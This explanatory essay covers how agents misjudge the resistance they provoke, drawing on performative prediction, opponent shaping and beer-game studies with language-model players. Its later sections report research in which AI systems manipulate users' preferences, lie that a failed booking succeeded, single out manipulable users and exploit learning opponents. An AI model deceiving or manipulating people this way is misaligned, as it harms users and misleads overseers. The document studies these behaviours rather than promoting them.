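Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested the method by adding simulated effects to census data on income. When the predictions came from a fixed linear rule, including them as an input made the second model worse at forecasting outcomes under a new predictor. When the predictions had noise added, were rounded or came from a more complex rule, the second model did about as well as one trained on data from the new predictor. In a test with 5,000 records, its errors grew as the new predictor moved further from the old one, so the researchers recommend changing predictors gradually.

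An agent that presses at 4 when it receives fewer than 50 complaints and at 8 otherwise could try the same approach, by comparing what happened after weeks with 49 complaints and after weeks with 50. But the framework assumes that a prediction affects only the person it concerns and doesn't change anyone's features. This assumption fails if earlier pressure provoked some of the complaints, or if opposition spreads from one person to another.

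### Learning from past changes of policy

An agent that has changed its policy several times can use those changes to estimate the response. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) does this with a version of gradient descent, the standard training method that repeatedly adjusts a model in the direction that reduces its loss fastest. This version divides the effect of an adjustment into the change in loss if the data stayed the same and the change caused by the data's reaction. Ordinary retraining counts only the first part. In the running example, the first part is a gain of 1 per unit of pressure, and the reaction takes away 1.4.

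Performative gradient descent estimates the reaction from past deployments. The learner summarises the data that followed each deployment, for example by averaging them, and divides the change in the summary by the change in the model. An agent that measured a settled resistance of 8.6 at a pressure of 4 and 10 at a pressure of 5 would estimate the reaction at 1.4. Each extra unit of pressure would then have a net effect of −0.4, so the agent would reduce its pressure.

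In one simulation, a seller set prices for five goods, and demand for each good fell as its price rose. A seller who fully retrained on the latest data, treating demand as fixed, stayed at the highest permitted prices, much as the agent stays at a pressure of 10. Performative gradient descent reached the prices that brought in the most revenue.

Outside drift, which the simulation did not include, could badly mislead the method. If outside change fell by 1 between the agent's two measurements, the agent would estimate the reaction at 0.4 and press harder. If it took the second measurement within four weeks of raising its pressure, it would find no reaction. Izzo and colleagues also assume that the learner knows the general form of the data's distribution.

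Small changes can also make the estimate less accurate. If each measurement of resistance may be off by 0.1, changing the pressure by 1 gives an estimate within 0.2 of the truth, but changing it by 0.1 could give one that is off by 2. Larger changes reduce this error, but the estimate can be misleading if the response isn't a straight line. The method also needs at least as many past changes as the model has parameters, so it suits a short price list better than a large neural network.

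### Borrowing a history from unaffected cases

A synthetic control is a weighted average of unaffected cases, used to estimate what would have happened to the affected case otherwise. The economists Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced the method in 2003 to estimate the economic cost of terrorism in the Basque Country, which they compared with a mix of other Spanish regions.

Suppose a firm tightens its rules in one town after the third month but doesn't change them in towns A and B. The analyst chooses weights for A and B so that the weighted average of their complaints matches the first town's complaints before the change. In this example, equal weights give an exact match.

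| Month | Town with the new rules | Town A | Town B | Average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| 2 | 14 | 16 | 12 | 14 |
| 3 | 12 | 10 | 14 | 12 |
| 4, after the change | 19 | 12 | 16 | 14 |

From the average, the analyst estimates that the town would have had 14 complaints in month 4 without the new rules, and attributes the other 5 to the rules. The analyst doesn't need to know what caused the ups and downs, as long as the same mixture of towns would have kept matching the town's complaints without the rules. A match over three months is weak evidence of this, because an analyst with enough towns to choose from can find a mixture that fits by chance.

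Like Lyall's comparison of villages, this method misses any reaction that the towns share. If news of the rules raised complaints by 2 in each of towns A and B, the analyst would attribute 3 complaints to the rules instead of 5. The agent in the running example can't use this method, because its pressure reaches its whole environment.

### Modelling how others learn

Resistance often comes from people or software that are also learning. An ordinary learning algorithm chooses its next step as if everyone else's behaviour were fixed. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (LOLA), Foerster and colleagues (2018) built a learner that calculates how its step will change what the other player learns next.

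Looking one round ahead may not be enough. Suppose a single opponent produces all the resistance, and its resistance moves half the remaining distance each round toward 1.4 for each unit of pressure. An extra unit of pressure then adds 0.7 to resistance after one round and 1.05 after two. A learner that looks one round ahead predicts a net gain of 0.3 and keeps pressing. It has to look at least two rounds ahead to predict that the added resistance will exceed the added pressure.

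In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate. Two LOLA learners mostly learned to cooperate in this game, while ordinary learners mostly betrayed each other. But each LOLA learner models the other as an ordinary learner, which is wrong when both use LOLA. Willi and colleagues (2022) designed COLA to remove this inconsistency. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu and colleagues, 2022) needs no explicit model of how the opponent learns. It treats the opponent's whole course of learning as one long game and plays that game many times. This can reveal slow reactions, but the opponent has to start afresh each time, which a firm's customers can't do.

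### How a wrong model hides the agent's part

Suppose the agent in the running example has settled at a pressure of 10 while outside change is 3. Resistance is 14 + 3 = 17 and the result is 3. If the agent's model leaves out the resistance the agent causes, the agent treats all 17 units as outside hostility. Its replay with no pressure then gives a result of 10 − 17 = −7, and it concludes that pressing makes it 10 a week better off. Pressing at this level actually makes it 4 a week worse off, as the section on drift showed.

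The agent won't discover the mistake through ordinary forecasting, because its forecast of 17 is right every week as long as it keeps its pressure at 10 and outside change stays at 3.

The error can also grow if the agent responds to hostility with more pressure. Suppose it starts with no pressure and measures a resistance of 3. It then repeatedly sets its pressure to half the latest resistance and waits for the reaction to settle. Pressure rises to 1.5 and resistance to 5.1, then pressure rises to 2.55 and resistance to about 6.6. Eventually pressure approaches 5 and resistance approaches 10. The agent now believes the world is more than three times as hostile as when it began, though nothing outside has changed, and its result has fallen from 7 to 5.

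### When learning makes a belief worse

Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack's *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (2018) proves that a similar loop can trap someone whose only initial mistake is to overrate himself. In their example, a team member is disappointed by the team's results and decides that his teammates are less able than he thought. He takes more control, which makes the results worse, and he blames his teammates for that too.

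In their model, output depends on the person's action e, his ability a, an outside condition φ that never changes, and random noise. He is certain that his ability is higher than it is and never revises this belief. He does revise his belief about φ, using Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence. In most of their analysis, better outside conditions call for a higher action, while greater ability calls for a lower one or makes no difference. One of their examples has the form

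output = a + φ − L(e − φ) + noise

where L is the loss from choosing the wrong action. The person sees the output but not the loss.

For a manager, φ could be the talent of his team and e the amount of work he delegates. Suppose he overrates his own ability by 1, and each unit of error in delegation lowers output by 0.8. (This simplifies the paper's loss function, which is smooth.) He starts with the right opinion of his team and delegates the right amount, but average output is 1 lower than he expected. He can explain the shortfall by concluding that the team is 0.56 less talented than he thought. The lower talent would account for 0.56 directly, and the other 0.44 would come from his having delegated too much to a team that weak.

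He therefore delegates 0.56 less, which actually reduces output. If he judges the team's talent by his latest results each time, his estimate is next too low by 1.05, then 1.49, then 1.88, and the error eventually approaches 5. If he couldn't change how much he delegated, the error would stay at 0.56.

At an error of 5, poor delegation lowers his output by 4 units, four times the amount by which he overrates himself. His expectations now match his average results, so he has no reason to reconsider. Heidhues and colleagues show that even with unlimited data, his beliefs would pass a test comparing the noise he infers with the noise he should expect.

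The manager's final error is larger when each unit of error in delegation causes a larger loss. If that loss were only 0.5, his belief would settle at an error of 2. A manager who underrated himself by 1 would do much less harm, even with a loss of 0.8 per unit. He would at first overrate his team and delegate too much, but the resulting losses would make him less optimistic about the team. He would end up overrating it by 0.56 and losing 0.44.

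The result depends on how ability and outside conditions enter the problem. If only the team's total ability mattered, the manager could overrate himself, underrate his colleagues by the same amount and still choose the best action. The proof that beliefs converge also requires that expectations match results at only one belief. The theorems are about overrated ability, so they don't directly cover an agent that denies provoking resistance. But both the manager and such an agent blame the world for damage caused by their own response to it.

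*Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* reports an experiment that supports the theory. Letting biased people experiment and gather new information didn't help them, and in some cases made matters worse.

### The beer game

People also misjudge their own part in a system when the delays are short and the rules are simple. The best-known demonstration is the beer distribution game, which *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) used to study how people manage stock. Four players act as a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, the factory decides how much beer to brew, and the others decide how much to order from the next player up the chain. The players pay for unsold stock and for orders they can't fill on time, and they try to keep the team's total cost low. Orders and deliveries take time to arrive, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

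The only outside change in the standard game is that customers buy 4 units a week for the first four weeks and 8 a week after that. Yet the players' orders swing widely, and their stocks go from severe shortages to large surpluses. In the 1989 version of *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, the average team's costs were about ten times a near-optimal benchmark.

Sterman found that players paid too little attention to goods they had ordered but not yet received. Suppose a shop is 4 crates short and deliveries take three weeks. If it orders 4 extra crates every week until the first delivery arrives, it will receive 12 extra crates. Similarly, the agent in the running example has already caused resistance that has not yet arrived. If it has held its pressure at 8 for a long time and then stops, another 54.4 units of resistance will arrive over the next six weeks.

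Most players blamed outside events for swings that their own decisions had produced. The mistake is easy to make. When a wholesaler runs short and delivers late, the retailer orders more to make up for it, and the wholesaler takes the larger orders as a sign that customers want more beer. Sterman suggests that blaming outside events also makes it harder for players to improve, because they don't look for the cause in their own decisions.

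### Language models in the beer game

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced all four players with language models and ran a 25-week game 30 times with each model, using the same step in demand.

| Model in all four roles | Average total cost | Highest cost in any run |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 |
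| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 |
| Qwen-3 4B after training on the game | 952 | 1,353 |

The human comparison came from more than 100 students in 12 classes. Long and colleagues report that GPT-5 mini's costs were 33% lower than the student teams' and Qwen-3 4B's were 77% lower. Combined with the averages in the table, these percentages imply two different human averages, about 5,900 and 6,900. All three models had average costs below both figures, but the costs in the worst runs of GPT-5 mini and Llama were higher than both.

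The researchers also replayed the game with customer demand fixed at 4, which removed the outside disturbance. This is easy in a simulated game but rarely possible elsewhere. Orders still varied considerably from run to run, especially further up the chain, so the agents were creating instability themselves. In the main game, having each agent choose the most common of 10 or even 100 sampled answers didn't solve the problem.

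Long and colleagues divide the variation in orders into a part driven by demand and a part driven by the agents' decisions. The second part is the variation that remains when the same demand is repeated, so it can understate how much variation the agents cause. If agents overreacted to demand in exactly the same way every time, the decision-driven part would be zero, even though their overreaction would be causing most of the swings.

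Training reduced the average cost and the variation between runs. The most effective version judged each order by the agent's own costs from that week to the end of the game. The model trained on random demand and then performed well on the step in demand. This shows that a model can learn to order well despite delays, but not that it has learned what causes the swings, since ordering steadily would also keep costs down.

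In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek and GPT models played a version in which weekly demand varied randomly between 0 and 8. Orders still varied more at each stage up the chain, and the models, like people, gave too little weight to goods in transit. Their orders were generally steadier than those in two human studies, though the typical GPT-4.1 team's orders varied slightly more than the typical human team's in one of those studies.

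Replacing only the wholesaler, distributor or factory with a stronger reasoning model lowered that player's cost but raised the total cost. Showing every player the others' stocks and unfilled orders made ordering steadier and removed this conflict between individual and total cost. Jiang and colleagues used models up to GPT-5, and Long and colleagues tested small or older models, so neither study provides much evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026.

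### Checks that can expose a bad model

An agent can test its model by predicting the results of its own probes before making them. The manager who underrates his team would predict that delegating one more unit of work will worsen his results by 0.8. It would actually improve them by 0.8, because he has been delegating too little. A few months of such trials would be strong evidence against his model, even though it forecasts his usual results perfectly.

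This kind of check can be much quicker than measuring the response accurately. Suppose the agent estimates from its records that each unit of pressure causes 3.4 units of resistance, when the true figure is 1.4. With probes of half a unit, it would need about 31 periods for an 80% chance of detecting the error, compared with 784 to show that pressure loses more than it gains. If its estimate were 1.2 instead, detecting the error would take more than 3,000 periods.

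The agent also has to treat a failed prediction as evidence against the model. A manager who is certain of his own ability would take the improvement as a sign that his team is slightly better than he thought, and leave his opinion of himself unchanged. This may help explain why experimenting doesn't always correct biased beliefs.

Placebo periods test whether a method finds effects where there can't be any. Suppose a synthetic control attributes 5 extra complaints to rules that changed in March. The analyst can repeat the calculation as if the rules had changed in an earlier month, using only data from before March. If gaps of 5 often appear in such tests, the March result is weak evidence that the rules did anything. An agent that has always pressed can use periods when its pressure had been steady for more than six weeks. A sound model should attribute none of the change in resistance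 during those periods to the agent. Neither check would catch an outside event that coincided with the real change.

The agent can calculate how strong an unrecorded cause would have to be to overturn its conclusion. In a simple linear model, the confounding bias is the cause's effect on resistance multiplied by how much the cause rises with each unit of pressure. Suppose the agent estimates from past records that each unit of pressure adds 1.4 units of resistance. An unrecorded cause that adds 2 units of resistance for each unit it rises, and rises by 0.2 with each unit of pressure, would account for 0.4 of this. The true effect would then be 1, and pressure would neither help nor harm the agent. For pressure to cause no resistance at all, the unrecorded cause would have to account for the whole 1.4.

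Recorded factors help us judge how strong a hidden factor would have to be to lower the estimate by a given amount. If leaving out a rival's prices would have changed the estimate of 1.4 by 0.1, a hidden factor would need four times that effect to bring the estimate down to 1, and 14 times to bring it to zero. The records can't rule out such a factor, but we can ask anyone who believes the resistance would have come anyway to name one that strong.

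## Deciding whether to change course

An agent often has to act before anyone can rule out every hidden factor. Suppose the agent in the running example has kept its pressure at 8 for years. It estimates from its tests that each unit of sustained pressure adds 1.4 units of resistance a week, with a standard error of 0.4, and it knows that each unit of pressure gains it 1.

### What an uncertain estimate implies

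Assume a flat prior, which treats every possible cost as equally likely before the data come in. The true cost then has roughly a normal distribution with a mean of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Pressure loses if the cost is above 1, so

probability that pressure loses = Φ((1.4 − 1) / 0.4) = Φ(1) ≈ 84%

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The table shows each option's long-run weekly result compared with no pressure. The last two columns use the ends of the 95% interval for the cost.

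| Option | Expected result | If the cost is 0.6 | If the cost is 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue at 8 | −3.2 | +3.2 | −9.6 |
| Ease off to 4 | −1.6 | +1.6 | −4.8 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop, but test between 0 and 1 | −0.2 | +0.2 | −0.6 |

Stopping has the best expected result. An agent that waited to change course until it could rule out a cost of 1 at the usual 5% level would keep pressing and lose an expected 3.2 a week. Easing off to 4 makes sense mainly if the response may be nonlinear. An agent that has only tested between 7.5 and 8.5 can then come down in steps and measure at each one.

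The 84% depends on the flat prior. If experience with similar strategies suggested a value of 0.8, also with a standard error of 0.4, combining the two estimates would give 1.1 with a standard deviation of 0.28, and the probability that pressure produces a net loss would fall to 64%. The standard error covers only chance variation, so confounding could make an estimate from past records less accurate than it implies.

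The decision also depends on how long the agent will stay in its role. If stopping causes a loss of 1.4, the agent doesn't make up that loss until week 17. A manager whose contract ends in three months therefore does better by continuing and leaving the resistance to a successor.

### Whether to test further

More testing is useful only if the result could change the agent's choice. An agent that has stopped would go back to pressing only if it learned that the cost was below 1. If it could learn the true cost for free, and then pressed at 8 whenever that paid, its average gain would be

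8 × 0.4 × [φ(1) − (1 − Φ(1))] = 8 × 0.4 × (0.242 − 0.159) ≈ 0.27 a week

where φ(1) is the height of the standard normal curve one standard deviation from its centre. Continuing at 8 during the test costs an expected 3.2 a week. Each week of testing would therefore take about 12 weeks to pay back, even if the test gave a perfect answer. Testing between 0 and 1 costs only 0.2 a week, and in the running example it is just as informative.

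Because real tests are imperfect, a second test as precise as the first would be worth only about 0.08 a week. It would take about four years if outside change varies independently from week to week, and the agent would then need another ten years to make up for what it lost by testing. An agent that won't operate that long should stop without testing again.

Continuing despite resistance can also make the data harder to interpret. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. In the paper's worst case, the users in an app's sample behave as the app predicts while the wider population does the opposite. A firm in that position could grow more confident from its existing customers' behaviour while being wrong about everyone else.

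### When resistance cannot be undone

An agent can be right to ease off even when pressure seems to bring a net gain, because some resistance is irreversible. Suppose each unit of pressure adds an estimated 0.8 to resistance, so that pressing at 8 gains the agent 1.6 a week, or 83 over a year. With ten years ahead of it, the agent must choose between stopping now and pressing for one more year. The extra year might lead its opponents to found the permanent organisation from the earlier example, which adds 3 to resistance every week.

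Over the remaining nine years, the agent would lose 1,404 because of the organisation, so a 6% chance of provoking it is enough to cancel the year's expected gain. If the agent had only two years left, it would lose 156 after the extra year, and the chance would have to exceed 53% to outweigh that gain. The same risk therefore matters much more early on, when the agent also knows least about how people will react. No learning method can remove this risk, since none can guarantee low policy regret in an environment whose responses can depend on everything the agent has ever done.

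An agent that eases off can usually press again later, so it loses little by being cautious. But sometimes easing off can't be undone, as when a government relaxes censorship and can't restore it. The agent then has to consider the chance of permanent change both from easing off and from continuing to press.

### Blaming the world and blaming oneself

An agent that blames the world for resistance it caused presses on, and may press harder, as in the loop of worry and control that Ngo described. The opposite error is to blame itself for all the resistance, which leads it to give up strategies that work. In the version of the running example where the coefficients sum to 0.6, pressure of 8 and outside change of 30 produce resistance of 34.8. An agent that took all the blame would estimate that each unit of pressure causes 4.35 units of resistance, so it would stop and lose 3.2 a week.

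In this example the two errors do about the same harm per week, but mistaken self-blame is easier to discover. An agent that stops because it blames itself expects resistance to fall by 34.8 within six weeks. Resistance actually falls by 4.8, which is strong evidence against the agent's belief if outside conditions are fairly steady. An agent that wrongly blames outside conditions keeps applying the same pressure, so it never produces the evidence that would correct its mistake.

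If the self-blaming agent thinks it is also responsible for the remaining 30 units, it may try to control events it had no part in. AI safety researchers have encountered this problem in work on impact measures, which penalise an AI system for making changes to the world that its task doesn't require. They call a system "clingy" if it prevents other people's changes as well as its own.

Suppose an office robot moves an old chair into the corridor, and an employee who sees it there decides to throw it away. If the measure penalises every change that would not have happened had the robot done nothing, the robot is penalised for the loss of the chair, so it has a reason to stop the employee. Penalising any change, whoever makes it, is worse because it gives the robot a reason to stop everyone from changing anything.

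Exempting changes that other people choose to make would fix this, but the robot would then face no penalty for using threats or persuasion to get the employee to throw the chair away. To avoid both problems, a designer has to decide which kinds of influence leave the other person responsible.

Most resistance consists of other people's choices, so an agent has to decide when to count those choices as effects of its own actions. If a firm never counted them, it would take no responsibility for its customers' departures, however badly it had treated them. But if it took responsibility for every choice its customers made, it would have a reason to manage their lives. To tell whether it caused customers to leave, the firm only needs to ask whether they would have left if it had acted in a specific different way. The answer doesn't settle who is to blame or give the firm a right to stop them.

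### The hope that insight brings restraint

An agent that could see the resistance it causes might restrain itself even if it had no concern for others. In the running example, an agent that knows the cost is 1.4 stops pressing to get better results. The best experimental support comes from LOLA, the learner that anticipates its opponent's learning. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, tested it in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where each player loses 1 a round if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. Pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98 a round, while pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06. The LOLA pairs learned tit-for-tat 81% of the time, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move.

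The ordinary learner did better even when only its opponent used LOLA, averaging −1.54 a round compared with −1.99 against another ordinary learner. Its LOLA opponent averaged −1.28. In a more complex game, LOLA learners also mostly avoided taking coins at each other's expense. They did so less reliably when they had to infer the other player's strategy from its behaviour, as most real agents would.

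The objection is that if an agent knows how its actions shape its environment, it can also shape that environment on purpose. Foerster and colleagues themselves call LOLA "a way to exploit a naive learner". *COLA* (2022) describes LOLA's behaviour as "arrogant", because each learner assumes it can shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped itself.

If the agent in the running example found a way to lower the cost of pressure from 1.4 to 0.6, pressing at 10 would earn it 4 a week more than not pressing, so the change would be worth up to 4 a week to it. An agent that didn't know it was causing resistance would have no reason to look for a way to lower that cost.

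*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) makes a related distinction between learning and steering. A firm that learns fits its model to people as they are, while one that steers also accounts for how the model will change them, and can move them towards behaviour that is easier to predict or more profitable. The most a firm can gain by steering depends on its performative power, which is the largest average change it can cause in people's data through any action open to it. In the paper's market model, two firms that offer perfect substitutes can each have no such power, because people can switch. An agent's understanding of how it changes people is therefore most dangerous when those people can't easily leave.

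### Learners that profit from the drift they cause

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports early experiments on when a learner will exploit drift that it causes itself. A news recommender, for example, can become more accurate by predicting its readers better or by driving away readers who are hard to predict. The paper calls an incentive hidden if the learner would not act on it even with ample training, and revealed if it would.

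One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next. Constant cooperation averages 0 a round, and constant defection averages −0.5. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so the agent was supposed to consider only the current round and always defect. They counted cooperation as a failure because it meant the agent was acting on its influence over the future. Restraint in the running example has the same form, since the agent gives up 1 now to save 1.4 later.

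In the other test, a learner predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the intended answer is zero for both. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other perfectly predictable in the next round. The learner can accept a slightly larger error now to get a smaller one later.

Ordinary learning algorithms almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Large populations often failed, even though the reward was the same. Selection favored learners whose earlier moves had improved their present conditions.

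Q-learning, a standard algorithm, failed without any such selection. In three of five runs it cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. It seldom changed its move, so most of its cooperative rounds followed other cooperative rounds, and cooperating looked about as good as defecting. A learner can therefore act on its influence over its environment without modeling that influence.

Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that any benefit from its actions went to another learner. This worked well in both tests, though the agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time when populations were small and selection was very frequent.

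It did not work in their simulated news service. Seeing an article there increased users' interest in its topic, and users became more or less loyal depending on how much the top article interested them. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner but also changed users' interests faster and further. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those trained this way caused more drift in users' interests than equally accurate ones trained normally. Drift was built into the simulation, so the result shows that a training method can increase it, but not how much drift real news services cause.

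### Later evidence

Later work suggests that looking further ahead can lead to either restraint or manipulation. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses clickbait as an example of restraint. Clickbait attracts clicks today but loses users' trust in the recommender, so a system that plans far enough ahead avoids it. The paper mentions this as one reason YouTube explored longer planning horizons.

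In their other main example, which goes the opposite way, a system can turn a user into a conspiracy theorist. He rates the first step at −100, but once he has changed, he rates each further step at +100. The total is zero after two steps and positive from the third step on. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a simple class of environments in which the influence can't be undone. If the person's average rating after the change is higher than the best the system could get without influencing them, a system that maximises those ratings will influence them once its horizon is long enough.

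*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result in language models trained on approval and disapproval from simulated users. In one task, a booking tool failed, and users tended to disapprove if the model told them. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. Disapproval fell, but users still had no booking. In another task, even when only 2% of users were open to manipulation, models learned to recognise them and behaved normally with everyone else. Extra safety training and filtering helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

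The clearest evidence that the same ability can serve either purpose comes from *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, in which Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of small language models on repeated games. One model, the shaper, received a running summary of past moves and updated only after its opponent had updated five times, so it could learn how its moves affected the opponent's learning.

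| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper cooperated just enough to keep its opponent cooperating, then gradually exploited it more. In the stag hunt, where both players get their highest payoff by cooperating, the shaper led its opponent to cooperate. When the researchers changed the shaper's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma so that mutual cooperation was best for it, it brought about cooperation in that game too. The games were simple and the model had about two billion parameters, so the scores are weak evidence of how well larger models would do. But the method was the same each time, and whether the opponent gained or lost depended on the shaper's payoffs.

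It is reasonable to hope that an agent will show restraint when its best response to resistance is to stop causing it. But if the agent can easily change how people react, doing so may serve its goals better than restraint.

### Easing off, making amends or weakening the opposition

Suppose a factory's managers learn that its night shifts cause most of the complaints they receive. They could end the night shifts, pay for the neighbours' soundproofing, or make it harder to complain. Each option would reduce the number of complaints, but only the first two would help the neighbours sleep better.

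The factory can use attribution to work out how many complaints its night shifts cause. That number isn't enough to choose between its options, because it leaves out what happens to the neighbours. In the running example, amends and suppression could both lower the cost of pressure from 1.4 to 0.6, and an agent that looked only at its own results would prefer the cheaper one.

A rule against all influence would prohibit suppression, but also much else. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for AI systems that can change people's preferences. Each either encouraged influence that people might not want or was too cautious to be practical. One required people's preferences to develop exactly as they would have without the system, which in most of their examples left inaction as the only choice. Another allowed influence only if every version of the person, before and after the change,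 would prefer it to inaction. That rule could permit useful teaching, but it can also leave inaction as the only choice when the versions disagree.

### Checking a claim about resistance

Someone judging an agent doesn't need to know its motives. Hardt and colleagues point out that an investigator can estimate how much a firm changes people's behaviour without knowing the firm's objective or understanding its market. The same questions can be asked in the same order whether the agent admits or denies causing the resistance.

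1. Ask what alternative the claim compares the agent's conduct with, and whether the agent could really have adopted it.
2. Check that the records cover the whole delay between action and reaction, including any reaction to announcements or rumours.
3. Find out why the agent pressed when it did. If trouble or calm prompted it, a simple correlation is misleading.
4. Look for changes in pressure that had nothing to do with outside conditions, such as coin tosses or accidents. If pressure never varied, its records support neither side.
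5. Check whether the comparison group could have reacted too, for example because it heard the news.
6. Ask the agent to predict what will happen to resistance if it eases off, and write the prediction down before it does.
7. Compare the estimated cost of pressure with zero to see whether the agent causes resistance, and with the gain to see whether the strategy defeats itself.
8. If resistance has fallen, find out whether people have less to object to or are less able to object.
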